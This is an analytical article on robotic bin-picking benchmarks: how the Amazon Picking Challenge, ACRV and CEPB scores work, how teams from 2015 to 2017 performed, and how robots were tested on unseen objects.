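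When time is short, the order of the attempts matters too. Team Delft's software put the picks worth the most points first and postponed any target it could not find. This is sensible if the robot is about equally likely to succeed with every item, but otherwise a team should sort by expected points. Under the 2015 rules, a 20-point pick that succeeds 50% of the time and otherwise yields the wrong item is worth 4 points on average. A 10-point pick that succeeds 90% of the time and otherwise ends in a drop is worth 8.7. If both take equally long, the robot should start with the 10-point pick. Order mattered in practice for Team Delft, which ended its picking run 15 seconds before the limit with targets still on the shelf.

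### Amazon's later rules and the ACRV percentage

The 2016 contest kept the values of 10, 15 and 20 points, the bonuses for difficult objects and the penalties for dropping, damaging or misplacing items. Each task involved twelve items and lasted up to 15 minutes. But under that year's clutter levels, a pick from a two-item bin, worth 15 points in 2015, would have earned 10. Equal scores from the two years therefore reflect different performances, even though the maximum for picking hardly changed, at 185 points.

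Stowing had a higher maximum score, 246 points, so raw scores exaggerate the gap between the two tasks. The Japanese team PFN scored 161 points for stowing and 105 for picking. The picking score is about a third lower in points, but the two scores are 65% and 57% of their maximums. Picking was still harder for all four of the best teams.

Team Delft and PFN tied at 105 in picking. The published results show the time of each team's first pick next to the tied scores, and this time, 30 seconds for Delft and 67 for PFN, apparently decided the winner. A tie-break like this favours a robot that starts with a quick, easy item rather than the most valuable one.

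Giving more points for picks from fuller bins only works if the organisers control the bins. Under the 2015 scale, the teams that built their own storage in 2017 could have earned more points per pick by making only two compartments and crowding all the items into them.

Leitner and colleagues chose a much simpler rule for the ACRV benchmark. The score is the percentage of items on the work order that the robot picks successfully, averaged over three runs of at most 15 minutes each. The runs must be consecutive so that a laboratory can't run the test ten times and report the best three. A pick is successful if the item ends up in the tote undamaged and the robot has not dropped it from higher than 35 cm. The laboratory also reports the time for each successful pick.

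This score is an order completion rate, so it is easy to understand and compare across robots. All targets count equally, and the difficulty depends on which of the four arrangements is chosen. Most arrangements have only four targets, so in those, one item changes the result of a run by 25 percentage points.

The ACRV rule would disqualify the bold robot's damaged item and give both imaginary robots 50%. The two wrong items would not affect the score, because the published rule deducts nothing for them. A fast enough robot could score 100% by tipping every object on the shelf into the tote, provided it broke nothing. A reader could not detect this from the percentage alone, but Leitner and colleagues require a video of the robot in operation, so the reader could spot it there and add a penalty.

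### The CEPB score

In the CEPB benchmark, the objects land at random, so some scenes are harder than others. To account for this, D'Avella and colleagues base the score on the difficulty of the objects, the clutter and, optionally, the time.

An object's difficulty d is the average of its four ratings (three for grippers, one for vision), so it lies between 1 and 3. The tuna can has a difficulty of 1.25 and the half-full Coca-Cola bottle has a difficulty of 3, so the bottle is worth 2.4 times as much. Without clutter, the score is the sum of the difficulties of the objects picked, divided by the number of objects N in the box.

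To allow for clutter, a person outlines every object in a picture of the starting scene and works out what fraction x of each one is covered. An S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, converts this fraction into a bonus:

c(x) = 0.5 ÷ (1 + e^(−30(x − 0.25)))

| Share of the object covered | Bonus c |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01 |
| 20% | 0.09 |
| 25% | 0.25 |
| 30% | 0.41 |
| 50% or more | 0.50 |

The average of these bonuses over all the objects in the box is the clutter factor γ (gamma). The complete score without time is then:

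score = (sum of difficulties picked ÷ N) × (1 + γ)

Suppose a box holds the ten objects in the easiest subset, whose difficulties add up to 17.5. Six are uncovered, two are 25% covered and two are at least half covered, so γ = (2 × 0.25 + 2 × 0.5) ÷ 10 = 0.15. If the robot picks seven objects with a total difficulty of 12, it scores 12 ÷ 10 × 1.15 = 1.38. The maximum for this scene is 17.5 ÷ 10 × 1.15 ≈ 2.01.

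The formula can be checked against the three trial runs that D'Avella and colleagues published, in which their robot scored 0.95, 1.60 and 1.14 out of maxima of 1.80, 1.72 and 1.97. It gives 0.95 for the first run if the five objects picked had a total difficulty of 9.25, and it comes within 0.02 of the 1.14 for the third. The second run's maximum of 1.72 must be wrong, because the same ten objects would give 1.75 even with no clutter. The robot picked eight objects in that run, and the two it left behind must have been worth at least 0.275 points together, so the true maximum was at least 1.87. The run with the most picks therefore had a harder scene than the run with five picks, although the printed maxima suggest that it had the easiest of the three.

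The formula has two weaknesses when used to compare runs. First, the clutter factor covers the whole scene, so a robot that picks only the uncovered objects still gets a bonus for the buried ones it leaves behind. Second, an object's value is the same whichever gripper the robot uses. A suction robot earns 1.75 for the joke book, which is easy to pick with suction, but only 1.5 for the foam brick, which is hard. D'Avella and colleagues had criticised earlier benchmarks for the same fault. Their balanced subsets reduce the problem but fully remove it only for robots that pick everything.

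Laboratories can choose whether to compete with or without a time limit. With one, the score is multiplied by

(T − t) ÷ T,

where t is the time taken and T is the maximum time. D'Avella and colleagues allow 40 seconds per grasp and two grasps per object, so T is 80 seconds times the number of objects. The 2024 contest had 20 objects, which gives 1,600 seconds, and RGMC ended each trial after 26 minutes. The team AIDIN-ROBOTURY picked all 20 objects in two of its trials. It scored 1.57 for the one that took 6:25 minutes and only 0.85 for the one that took 15:58, after a loose bolt had put its suction cup out of action.

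The results of the two lowest-placed teams do not fit the formula. TCS Smart Machines received 0.54 for picking two objects in 11 minutes, but the formula gives at most about 0.24 for that, even with the two hardest objects in the most cluttered scene possible. Its other two trials lasted the full 26 minutes, which should have reduced the scores to almost zero, but the table lists 0.30 and 0.26. Either the judges used an additional rule or the table contains errors.

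The time factor multiplies the whole score, so each extra second takes away more points when the robot has already picked a lot. Suppose a robot in the 20-object contest has picked objects with a total difficulty of 33 after 800 seconds, and a nail (difficulty 2.75) is within reach. If the robot is certain to succeed, trying to pick the nail raises its expected score only if the attempt takes less than about 61 seconds. With a 50% chance of success, the limit is 32 seconds. The rules let a robot end its run early by moving to a pose that the team announced beforehand. Extra objects can add little to the score. THUDA earned 0.70 points for 10 objects in 6:45 minutes and 0.73 for 14 objects in 12:46.

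The CEPB score has no negative points. An object that falls off the table can't be put back, so the robot only loses the chance to earn that object's points. The formula doesn't deduct points for damage either, whereas the 2015 rules deducted five points for each broken item. RGMC reported that some grippers in 2024 squeezed so hard that they damaged or broke fragile objects such as the plastic cup and the cracker box. The strong grip helped them hold badly grasped objects.

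### How a warehouse would score the same run

A robot neither gains nor loses points for skipping an item in a contest, but in a warehouse somebody has to fetch the skipped item because a customer has ordered it. If a robot picks each item correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others, it completes only 73% of three-item orders and 28% of twelve-item orders without help.

Picking an item from a crowded bin is also no more useful to a warehouse than picking it from an uncrowded one. Under the 2015 rules, two picks from the fullest bins earned 40 points and three picks from one-item bins earned 30, although the three picks would be more useful to a warehouse. The extra points make sense in a research contest, which is meant to draw teams towards hard cases, but they make the total a poor measure of useful output.

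The penalty for errors would change as well. If a person picks whatever the robot can't, a successful attempt saves one manual pick, while a failure saves nothing and creates extra work or losses equal to c manual picks. Leaving aside the robot's own time, an attempt is worthwhile when its probability of success, p, is greater than c ÷ (1 + c). The 2015 threshold of 44% for a two-item bin corresponds to c = 0.8, which would mean that removing the wrong item sets the warehouse back by less than one manual pick. That may be realistic if a scale or camera catches the error straight away and the robot can put the item back. If the wrong product reaches a customer and the extra work and losses equal 20 manual picks, the robot should try only when its chance of success is at least 95%.

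If nobody is available to take over, the robot can't skip items, and when the order can leave depends on how long the most difficult item takes. The fixed picking sequence that RGMC introduced in 2026 comes closer to this situation. The robot receives the name of each target through a connection that imitates an industrial controller, and it may have to search for the target and push other objects aside.

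## What Amazon's three competitions found

In each of Amazon's contests, many teams tackled the same problem, so the results showed which designs worked under that year's rules. The tasks changed every year, so scores from different years can't be compared directly.

| Contest and task | Teams | Time limit | Winner | Winner's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 picking | 26 | 20 min | TU Berlin | 10 of 12 items, 148 of 190 points |
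| 2016 picking | 16 | 15 min | Team Delft | 9 of 12 items, 105 of 185 points |
| 2016 stowing | 16 | 15 min | Team Delft | 11 of 12 items, 214 of 246 points |
| 2017 stowing | 16 | 15 min | MIT-Princeton | 20 of 20 items |
| 2017 picking | 16 | 15 min | Nanyang | 257 points |
| 2017 final (stowing, then picking) | 8 | 30 min | ACRV | 14 of 16 items stowed, 9 picked, 272 points |

### 2015: 26 teams, 36 picks

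Correll and colleagues report that the 26 teams picked 36 of a possible 312 items, or 12%, with twelve items on each work order. The teams also removed seven wrong items and dropped four. Two robots made nearly half of the correct picks. TU Berlin's picked ten correct items and one wrong one, scoring 148 points, and MIT's picked seven for 88. Team Grizzly, from Oakland University and the company Dataspeed, came third with three items and 35 points. Six of the other ten teams with positive scores picked a single item. The remaining 13 teams scored zero or less or made no attempt, including two that set up their robots but could not get them working well enough to start.

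Correll and colleagues put the best robot's speed at about 30 items an hour with a 16% failure rate. A person does a harder version of the job at about 400 items an hour with very few errors. The robot's figures come from one 20-minute run, in which it delivered ten of its twelve items.

In *Lessons from the Amazon Picking Challenge*, Eppner, Höfer and colleagues report that the Berlin team later recreated all five shelf layouts and ran the unmodified robot twice on each. The paper also mentions "nine additional experiments", so the contest run may be one of the ten. Across the ten runs, the robot delivered 85 of the 120 targets (29% missing), or about 26 an hour, and scored 117.6 points on average. The contest run scored above that average, but nine of the ten runs would still have won.

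The robot was a seven-jointed arm on a wheeled base. Its end-effector was the crevice nozzle of a vacuum cleaner with a suction cup on the tip, and it could lift 1.5 kg. The robot picked items from above or from the side. In both cases it deliberately used the cup to press the item against the floor, a wall or a neighbouring item, so it did not need the item's exact position. Its control program had 50 transitions between states, and 34 of them dealt with errors such as touching the shelf by accident. The vision program relied on the known shape of the shelf and the known contents of each bin, so it only had to tell a few products apart.

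The 35 failures in the ten runs show the limits of this design:

| Cause of failure | Number |
|---|---|
| Target misidentified or its outline wrong | 13 |
| Bulky item stuck in the bin | 9 |
| Small item missed | 9 |
| Item knocked out of place | 2 |
| Suction failed on the mesh pencil cup | 2 |

Eight of the stuck items were large boxes that the robot had to tilt to get out of the bin. It never succeeded, because it could not plan how to turn an item inside the bin. It also missed the spark plugs in nine of ten attempts, because it made the final reach without checking its position and the errors added up.

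How often robots picked each product in the contest depended on the arrangement as well as the object. The glue bottle, the Oreo cookies and the spark plugs were targets in every layout, so robots had the same number of chances to pick each. They picked the glue bottle seven times, the cookies three times and the spark plugs once. The bottle had the best position, but it was not an especially easy object to pick. The Berlin robot knocked it over in five of the ten later runs, though it could usually try again from above because no other items were in the way.

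Robots also picked each of the two paperbacks three times, which surprised Correll and colleagues. In several of these picks, the suction cup held the book by one cover while the pages dangled. These picks counted as successes, although carrying a book this way could damage it.

### 2016: the scores of the best teams

Team Delft, from Delft University of Technology and the company Delft Robotics, won both tasks of the second contest, which had fuller bins and gave teams less time than the 2015 contest.

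Delft's robot was an industrial arm with seven joints, mounted on a rail that let it move sideways along the shelf. The team trained a neural network on about 20,000 pictures of the products and then on about 500 labelled pictures of the actual shelf and tote. Hernandez and colleagues report that the network found the products in an image within 150 milliseconds and almost without error. For rigid items, the software then estimated position and orientation by fitting a stored 3D model to the camera data. It tried possible grasps in order of quality until it found one with a collision-free path into the bin and back out. The Berlin robot had used contact with its surroundings to guide its movements, whereas Delft's treated contact with anything but the target item as a collision.

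In the stowing task, the robot put away 11 of 12 items in 7 min 10 s and had to repeat only one pick. It dropped the twelfth item while handling another. Putting the items on the shelf took little skill, because the robot could use prepared movements that blindly pushed any items already in the bin towards the back.

In the picking task, the robot delivered nine of 12 items in 14 min 45 s, a rate of 37 an hour. It dropped one target and failed to pick the other two, and it also dropped an item it had not been asked for. It moved five items to other bins to clear the way, which made two of the picks possible. Hernandez and colleagues give the robot's speed as about 100 items an hour, which is close to its rate of 92 an hour in the stowing run but well above its picking rate.

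Most of the difficulty in picking came from the ban on contact, which made the software reject many targets in crowded bins. Sometimes the items blocked each other and the robot could not remove any of them. The team concluded that manipulation requires contact with the surroundings, and that a reliable robot would need to sense forces and have a gripper that yields on contact. Two of its members, Hernandez Corbato and Bharatheesha (2020), also blamed the deep bins and gravity, which acted at right angles to the direction in which the robot had to pull items out.

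The four best teams scored as follows:

| Team | Stowing (maximum 246) | Picking (maximum 185) |
|---|---|---|
| Team Delft | 214 (87%) | 105 (57%) |
| NimbRo Picking | 186 (76%) | 97 (52%) |
| PFN | 161 (65%) | 105 (57%) |
| MIT | 164 (67%) | 67 (36%) |

The best picking score in 2016 was only 57% of the maximum, though Team Delft's stowing score might pass as almost perfect. Leitner and colleagues nevertheless wrote shortly after the contest that the best teams had "scored almost perfectly", and took this as a sign that the task was solved. Counting items instead of points gives a somewhat better picking result, but NimbRo still left two of the 12 items on the shelf. Leitner and colleagues were arguing for a new benchmark with harder tasks, but that benchmark tests picking from a shelf, which the 2016 teams were far from mastering. Leitner and colleagues' own robot, which they called representative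 of the state of the art, came sixth in picking with 42 points, or 23% of the maximum.

NimbRo picked ten items, which gave it the highest order completion rate among the medallists, but it came third. The University of Bonn reports 97 points for those ten items, while Team Delft earned 105 for nine, because picks differed in value and teams lost points for errors.

The contest does show progress across the field. The average picking score of the ten best teams rose by 38%, according to Hernandez and colleagues. Based on the published 2015 scores, that is a rise from about 40 points to about 55, even though the bins were fuller and the time limit was shorter. The winning score fell from 148 to 105 over the same period. More teams had a working robot, but none came as close to the maximum score as TU Berlin had in 2015 with a sparsely filled shelf.

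### 2017: three tasks, three winners

The third contest brought 16 teams from ten countries to Nagoya. Half the items in each task were new to the teams, who received them 45 minutes before their run. The contest had a stowing round with 20 items, a picking round with ten, and a combined final for the best eight teams.

The MIT-Princeton team won the stowing round, and its robot was the only one to stow all 20 items. *Robotic Pick-and-Place of Novel Objects in Clutter with Multi-Affordance Grasping* (2017) reports that the robot made 24 attempts with suction, of which 58% succeeded, and eight with its fingers, of which 75% succeeded. Although the overall success rate was 63%, the robot finished the task because it detected its failures and had time to try again.

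Its method suited the stowing task well. *What are the important technologies for bin picking?* (Fujita, Domae and colleagues, 2020), written by members of the four best stowing teams, describes how the robot took whichever item looked easiest to grasp, held it up to cameras and only then identified it. This avoids recognising objects in a pile. It also adds no unnecessary lifts in stowing, because the robot has to move every item anyway.

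Team Nanyang, from Singapore, came second in stowing and won the picking round with 257 points. NimbRo was second in picking with 245, and the third-placed team scored 160. NimbRo picked all ten items on its order. Schwarz and colleagues report that its run took just under nine minutes, or about 67 picks an hour.

AMTIL, an Australian manufacturing association, reported that the Australian team, ACRV, stood fifth after these two rounds. MathWorks' *A unique robot takes home big prize in the Amazon Robotics Challenge* (2017) attributes that placing to the robot dropping an item after taking it out of the tote. ACRV then scored 272 points in the final and won the contest.

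Morrison and colleagues, from the winning team, compared the eight finalists using videos and score sheets. In their table, they counted a grasp as successful if the robot lifted any item, even just to move it aside. The penalties cover mistakes such as dropping an item or recording the wrong location.

| Team | Successful grasps | Time per attempt | Penalties / items stowed and picked | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
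| ACRV | 33 of 52 (63%) | 30 s | 1 / 23 | 272 |
| NimbRo Picking | 33 of 57 (58%) | 29 s | 0 / 22 | 235 |
| Nanyang | 23 of 43 (53%) | 32 s | 1 / 25 | 225 |
| IITK-TCS | 19 of 24 (79%) | 40 s | 3 / 20 | 170 |
| MIT-Princeton | 43 of 65 (66%) | 25 s | 0 / 15 | 115 |
| NAIST-Panasonic | 21 of 43 (49%) | 35 s | 5 / 15 | 90 |
| IFL PiRo | 18 of 23 (78%) | 59 s | 7 / 14 | 30 |
| Applied Robotics | 3 of 6 (50%) | 101 s | 0 / 2 | 20 |

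The counts are not entirely reliable. Nanyang and IITK-TCS are listed with more items moved than successful grasps, which is possible only if their robots sometimes lifted two items at once. Still, the table shows that neither a high grasp success rate nor a high speed was enough to win. IITK-TCS came fourth with the highest success rate, and MIT-Princeton came fifth despite being the fastest and having no penalties.

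MIT-Princeton's robot lifted items 43 times but stowed or picked only 15. It grasped items before identifying them, which probably explains much of the difference. When a robot works this way and has to pick ten particular items from a crowded box, most of the items it lifts are the wrong ones.

According to Morrison and colleagues, the five best teams stowed roughly the same number of items at a similar speed but differed in how well they picked. The remaining targets became harder to reach as the run went on, and many teams gave up before the end.

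### Cartman's winning run

ACRV's Cartman was a sliding frame with a working space of about one cubic metre. Its wrist carried a suction cup on one side and a pair of parallel jaws on the other, and turned 180° to switch between them. Hernandez and colleagues had recommended interchangeable grippers after the 2016 contest, because it had been difficult to handle the variety of products with a single tool. Cartman cost less than $24,000, according to MathWorks. Robotics 24/7's *Australian team wins Grand Championship at 2017 Amazon Robotics Challenge* (2017) says it was the only robot of its kind at the 2017 contest and probably the cheapest.

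Wade-McCue, Kelly-Boxall and colleagues (2017), in *Design of a Multi-Modal End-Effector and Grasping System*, attribute the win to redundancy. The robot had several simple ways to grasp an item. If the depth camera gave a clean picture of the item, the software chose a point on a suitable surface. If the depth data were patchy, it aimed for the middle of the item. With no depth data, the robot lowered the tool until the scales under the box or the airflow in the suction hose showed contact. The robot also stored up to three suction points per item, so when a grasp failed it could try the next one without taking another picture.

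In the final, Cartman stowed 14 of 16 items and picked nine in 27 minutes. The rules specified an order of ten items, but Morrison and colleagues write that the robot picked "all 9 items" and, elsewhere, all the *available* ordered items. The tenth was most likely one of the two items the robot had failed to stow. NimbRo's robot also stowed 14 of 16, and Schwarz and colleagues explain that it could not pick one of its ten targets because that item had never reached the storage. Wade-McCue and colleagues describe the order as drawn only from successfully stowed items, but if so, neither robot should have had an item missing.

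Cartman's order completion rate is therefore 90% if the unavailable item counts and 100% if it doesn't. NimbRo picked eight items, so its rate is 80% or 89%. The choice also explains why MathWorks could write that Cartman completed the final stage, while Schwarz and colleagues say that no team stowed and picked everything required.

The last item on Cartman's order lay at the bottom of a storage box, hidden from the camera. The robot moved the items on top of it until the target appeared. The team had added this search ability while preparing for the competition, and no other team picked all its available items. Picking the last item also earned Cartman a bonus for finishing early. In the stowing round, a team that completed the task received one point for every five seconds left. If the same rate applied in the final, the remaining three minutes were worth about 36 points, nearly all of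 Cartman's 37-point winning margin.

NimbRo also came close to finishing. Its ninth available item was a cup made of thin wire, which the robot managed to grasp once. But the scales gave an imprecise weight, so the robot treated the cup as the wrong item and put it back. Schwarz and colleagues think the scales may have kept the team from winning. The same weight check had helped the robot avoid penalties in the final.

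Morrison and colleagues put Cartman's speed at about 120 picks an hour. This matches one attempt every 30 seconds, but not every attempt succeeded. In the final, the robot stowed or picked 51 items an hour. In a 7.2-hour test, 622 of its 863 attempts (72%) succeeded, or about 86 an hour. Wade-McCue and colleagues report 83% for what appears to be the same test, because they exclude misidentification failures and count only items the robot already knew. Neither percentage includes the mesh pencil cup, which the team left out because Cartman could not pick it up when it lay on its side.

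### When the parts did not work together

Many of the low scores are weak evidence of how well a robot could see or grasp. Correll and colleagues found that some 2015 teams failed because of last-minute software changes. Team A.R.'s wound-up vacuum hose and the overhead lights that interfered with Duke's cameras were problems that had not come up in the laboratory. Some teams said they had built too many components themselves and had no time to make them robust. Others used ready-made software and found that it hid functions they needed to change. Eleven of the 25 surveyed teams used MoveIt!, a popular package for planning robot movements, but none of the top three did.

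NimbRo's results in 2017 show how much a fault of this kind can matter. A short circuit on the evening before the stowing round destroyed the robot's control computer. The team replaced it overnight but had no time for a full test, and the robot ran with the wrong item weights. It dropped nearly every item it picked up back into the tote because the weights didn't match, and it scored 20 points. A day later, with the weights corrected, it scored 245 points in the picking round and came second. Anyone judging the robot by its stowing score alone would have badly underestimated its vision and grippers.

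A warehouse operator would count such a failure against the robot, and a contest that tests whole systems should too. But a low score is poor evidence against a particular method unless the judges or the team can say what went wrong. This applies to the 13 unsuccessful teams of 2015. One of them, Team SFIT, had built twelve small wheeled robots to drag items out of the bins onto a conveyor belt. It scored no points, which Correll and colleagues say makes the idea difficult to compare with the others.

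The winning teams prepared for faults that arise when components work together. TU Berlin combined its components early and tested them together under difficult conditions. ACRV regularly rehearsed complete contest runs, including situations designed to make the robot fail. In a day-long test, ACRV's robot, Cartman, recovered from all but ten of its 241 failed attempts without help.

The results also depend on who took part. Of the 157 members of the 25 teams surveyed in 2015, half were graduate students and only 23 were professional engineers. If the rule that teams had to release their designs kept companies away, as Correll and colleagues suspected, the contest measured what mostly academic groups could build in a few months, not the limits of what industry could do. But the rule did not deter every company. Delft Robotics helped win the 2016 contest, and several robot manufacturers had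 lent equipment to the 2015 teams free of charge.

### The skills that teams could avoid

Many robots succeeded because their designers had found a way to avoid a difficult part of the task. Suction, for example, largely removed the need to plan a grasp, because the cup needs only one area of contact. In the 2015 survey, eight of the nine teams that used suction scored points, compared with five of the 16 that relied on fingers alone.

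This does not prove that suction caused the difference, because stronger teams may have been more likely to choose it. MIT also came second even though, according to *Design and Development of an automated Robotic Pick & Stow System* (2017), it used suction only for the few items that its jaws could not pick up.

Most teams in 2015 planned their robots' movements, but TU Berlin did not. Correll and colleagues also list MIT as not using motion planning, but say it generated its robot's paths with a planning and control toolbox. They say the shelf was built to give people easy access, so a robot could reach in without steering around many obstacles. However, third-placed Team Grizzly relied on simple planning and did not react to sensors during a movement. In 2016, Team Delft planned everything and won. The contests therefore show that a robot could win without planning when the bins were sparse,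 not that planning was a mistake.

Cartman used a motion planner, but its linear axes made the problem so simple that planning a path took 0.02 seconds on average.

The 2017 teams could also make the task easier through their storage design. ACRV and NimbRo used boxes that resembled the totes, while Nanyang built drawers that expanded to spread the items out. Fujita and colleagues, who include a member of the Nanyang team, say this turned the hard problem of picking from a pile into the simpler one of picking from a wide, flat surface. The drawers helped a robot with no fingers win the picking round.

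Amazon's rules also made the task easier that year by never placing two copies of the same product in one container, so a robot did not have to work out where one copy ended and the next began. NimbRo had developed a program to estimate each item's exact pose, because the team expected objects that the robot could hold only in very specific places, but it never needed the program in the contest. The robot got a good grasp on every item by aiming for the middle of its visible surface, or near its centre of mass if it was heavy.

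### Good engineering or a good fit to the rules?

Eppner and colleagues see such solutions as good engineering. They argue that changing the hardware can be simpler and more reliable than writing software for a difficult problem, and that researchers should look for reasonable assumptions instead of always solving the most general case. A company buying a robot would presumably agree, since it wants the items picked and doesn't care whether the robot planned its grasps. Every team had the same options, but most teams missed the best ones in 2015.

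The other interpretation is that a high score mainly shows how well a robot fits the rules. Correll and colleagues themselves warn that the loosely filled bins may have steered teams towards suction and simple jaws. Fujita and colleagues argue that a contest score does not directly show whether a technology is suitable for practical use, because a single number leaves out too much about how the system behaves. They propose measures from reliability engineering instead, such as the average time between failures and the average time to recover from one.

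The 2017 results support this second interpretation. MIT-Princeton had the best stowing robot, but within a few days it came fifth in the final, which was won by a team that had previously been fifth. Some of this was probably chance, since each team had only one official run per task. Another plausible reason for MIT-Princeton's drop is that its method suited a task in which every item had to be moved, and wasted time when only some did.

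The two views are compatible, and which one matters more depends on the shortcut. Suction is useful in a warehouse too, because many products have smooth surfaces or packaging. Knowing what is in each bin is also realistic if the warehouse database is correct. The free space around the items in 2015 was unrealistic, because Amazon packs its real bins densely. TU Berlin's robot could also win without removing a large box that had to be tilted, but in a warehouse someone else would have had to fetch those boxes. Its 148 points are therefore good evidence that a suction robot that uses contact can work on a sparsely filled shelf, but much weaker evidence that the same robot would work in a full bin.

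Cartman's win is harder to interpret because ACRV changed so much at once. In 2016, using a jointed arm and Amazon's pod, the team came sixth in picking and 14th in stowing. A year later it had a new frame, new tools, new recognition software and its own storage. NimbRo provides a partial comparison. It used two jointed arms over similar open red boxes and came within 37 points of Cartman in the final. Cartman's straight axes may have helped, but NimbRo's result suggests that jointed arms can do nearly as well when they don't have to reach into a deep shelf. Cartman's win therefore doesn't show that a similar robot would succeed in a warehouse that keeps its pods.

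## Testing robots on objects they have not seen

Large shops constantly add products, so a warehouse robot is of limited use if it can pick only the items its developers have practised with. For this reason, picking tests since 2017 have often included "unseen" objects. The results are easy to misread because "unseen" has several meanings, and because a robot may recognise a new item but fail to grasp it, or grasp it without recognising it.

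### What the robot gets beforehand

Three quite different tests go by the same name:

| What the robot gets before the run | What the test mainly measures |
|---|---|
| Pictures of the new item, often the item itself, and time to train | How quickly the robot and its team can learn an item |
| Only a product picture or a name | How well the robot matches a description to a real object |
| Nothing | How well the robot can take hold of an unfamiliar thing |

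If a robot has no information about the items, it cannot be told which one to fetch. It can only pick up whatever it finds, so the test measures only grasping. If the robot has a picture or a name, it can be asked for a specific item, but it still has to find that item, which may look quite different under warehouse lighting from what the picture or name suggests. If the team has the item itself and time to train, it can photograph the item under the same lights and with the same camera that the robot will use.

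An 80% success rate after half an hour of training is therefore much weaker evidence of generalisation than 80% from a single product picture.

### Identifying an item and grasping it

A suction cup can easily hold a cardboard box of a new brand of tea. Finding that box among other boxes is harder, and impossible without a picture or a name. A program can learn to recognize a mesh pencil cup from a few photographs, but a suction cup still cannot hold it.

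Cartman's 7.2-hour test shows that a robot can recognise an item and still fail to grasp it. Morrison and colleagues sorted the test's 168 failed grasps by cause. In about 92 of them, the robot had identified the item correctly and could reach it. Errors in finding or outlining the item caused only about 46. The test used 13 items from Amazon's set and four that were new to the robot (a plush monkey, a metal pet bowl, a scrubbing brush and some squeaky balls). Yet 40% of the failed grasps involved one familiar item, a small, flat pair of scissors from Amazon's set.

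### The 2017 rule

In Amazon's first two contests, teams knew all the products in advance. In 2017, they knew only half, which came from a set of 40. They received the other half 45 minutes before their run, according to Morrison and colleagues, although the MIT-Princeton team's paper, *Robotic Pick-and-Place of Novel Objects in Clutter with Multi-Affordance Grasping*, gives the time as 30 minutes. Amazon also supplied product pictures, weights and 3D scans. Each team got different items, but Amazon chose similar kinds of object for everyone to make the sets equally difficult.

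The rule thus tested fast learning with human help, since team members could look at a new item and tell the robot how to handle it. Cartman used suction by default, and its team manually chose the jaws for porous or floppy items such as gloves. For each object, Schwarz and colleagues set the probability that the NimbRo robot would try suction rather than its fingers.

Amazon's scores don't separate known and new items, but a high total can show that a robot stowed at least some new ones. MIT-Princeton's robot stowed all 20 items in the stowing round, including the ten new ones. Cartman stowed 14 of 16 items in the final. If eight of the 16 were new, it stowed at least six of them, because at most eight of the 14 were known. A robot that stowed eight items or fewer could have stowed only known ones, so its total doesn't show whether it stowed any new items.

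### How Cartman learned new items

Cartman's vision program was based on RefineNet, an existing neural network that assigns every pixel in a picture to an object. Before the contest, the team trained it on about 200 labelled pictures of cluttered scenes with the 40 known items, for 200 epochs (passes through the training pictures). When the new items arrived, the team followed a fixed procedure:

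1. Team members moved the robot's own camera to the position above the tote that it would have during the run.
2. They placed two new items in the tote, one in each half, and took a picture. They then changed the items' position and orientation and took another, until they had seven poses of each item.
3. A program that had learned what the background looked like cut out the two items. It could label them automatically because each stayed in its own half. A person checked every outline and corrected it where necessary.
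4. The software added the new pictures to the old ones and continued training the network on both until shortly before the run.

The first three steps took about seven minutes and required 56 pictures for 16 new items, the number in the picking round. Each training epoch took about 130 seconds on four graphics cards, so the usual 13 epochs took 28 minutes. More pictures would have improved accuracy only slightly, and using seven per item left the team time to repeat the whole procedure if something went wrong.

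To evaluate the network, the team used 67 pictures showing between one and 20 known and new items. It measured accuracy with the F0.5 score, which combines two quantities. Precision, P, is the share of the pixels labelled as a given item that really belong to it. Recall, R, is the share of the item's pixels that the network found. The score is

F0.5 = 1.25 × P × R ÷ (0.25 × P + R).

It gives more weight to precision, whereas the more common F1 score, 2 × P × R ÷ (P + R), treats the two equally. The difference is clear for two imaginary networks:

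| | Precision | Recall | F1 | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels too little | 80% | 40% | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Labels too much | 40% | 80% | 0.53 | 0.44 |

Morrison and colleagues chose F0.5 because a label that extends onto a neighbouring item is more likely to ruin a grasp than one that misses part of the target. If the label is too small, a suction cup aimed at its middle still lands on the right item.

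Cartman's network had a mean F0.5 of 0.62. Precision and recall of 62% each would give this score, as would 70% precision with 43% recall. The score fell as scenes became more cluttered. It combines known and new items, so it doesn't show how much of the error came from the new ones.

The robot could win despite a score of 0.62 because it didn't need to label the whole scene correctly. It grouped the items by height and, within the top group, chose the one the network had labelled with the highest confidence. When no wanted item was visible from above, it took two close-up pictures, each showing half the box and so fewer items. It also weighed each item after lifting it, which caught many wrong labels.

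The team had considered deep metric learning, which needs no training on the spot and recognises items by how similar they look to stored examples. *Semantic Segmentation from Limited Training Data* (2017), the paper on the team's vision system, compares this method with the retrained network, which gave better results.

### Grasping first, then matching pictures

The MIT-Princeton team used metric learning only on items that the robot had already lifted out of the pile. The team did no training on the new items.

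The robot chose a grasp using a neural network that estimated how likely a grasp was to succeed at each point in the picture, whatever the object was. The robot could apply suction from above or from the side, close its jaws from above, or slide one finger between an item and the wall. The team trained the network on pictures in which people had marked good and bad places to grasp. On test pictures, the network's first choice for suction was in an area marked as suitable 92% of the time, compared with 35% for a simpler rule that looked for flat surfaces.

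That result is weaker evidence about new objects than it looks. The team split its 1,837 pictures into training and test sets randomly or in a similar way, and did not report separate results for known and new objects. Finding a spot that looks suitable for suction is also easier than picking up the item. In the stowing round, only 58% of the robot's suction attempts succeeded.

The recognition test does separate the two groups. One network converted pictures from the robot's cameras into lists of 2,048 numbers, and another did the same for product pictures. Training made the lists more similar for pictures of the same object and less similar for pictures of different objects. The robot could then identify the item in its gripper by finding the product picture with the closest list. To add a new item, the team only had to add its product pictures.

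In each trial, the program had to choose among 20 objects, ten known and ten new, so a random guess would be right 5% of the time. The team compared several versions:

| Version | Known objects | New objects | Published mixed result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised in known objects | 99.7% | 29.5% | 78.1% |
| Designed for new objects | 56.8% | 82.1% | 64.6% |
| Both, after first deciding whether the object is known | 93.6% | 77.5% | 88.6% |

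The specialised version scores higher on the mixed test than the one designed for new objects, although it gets most new objects wrong. Its lead depends on the mix of test pictures, about 69% of which must have shown known objects to produce these scores. With equal numbers of known and new objects, as in Amazon's contest, the specialised version would score 64.6% and the one designed for new objects 69.5%. The combined version would fall to 85.6%.

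In the stowing round, the robot identified every item correctly, but it also used item weights supplied by Amazon, and green screens gave its cameras a uniform background. The perfect result therefore does not measure how well product pictures work by themselves. The robot also had only twenty candidates to choose from, far fewer than the number of products in a large warehouse.

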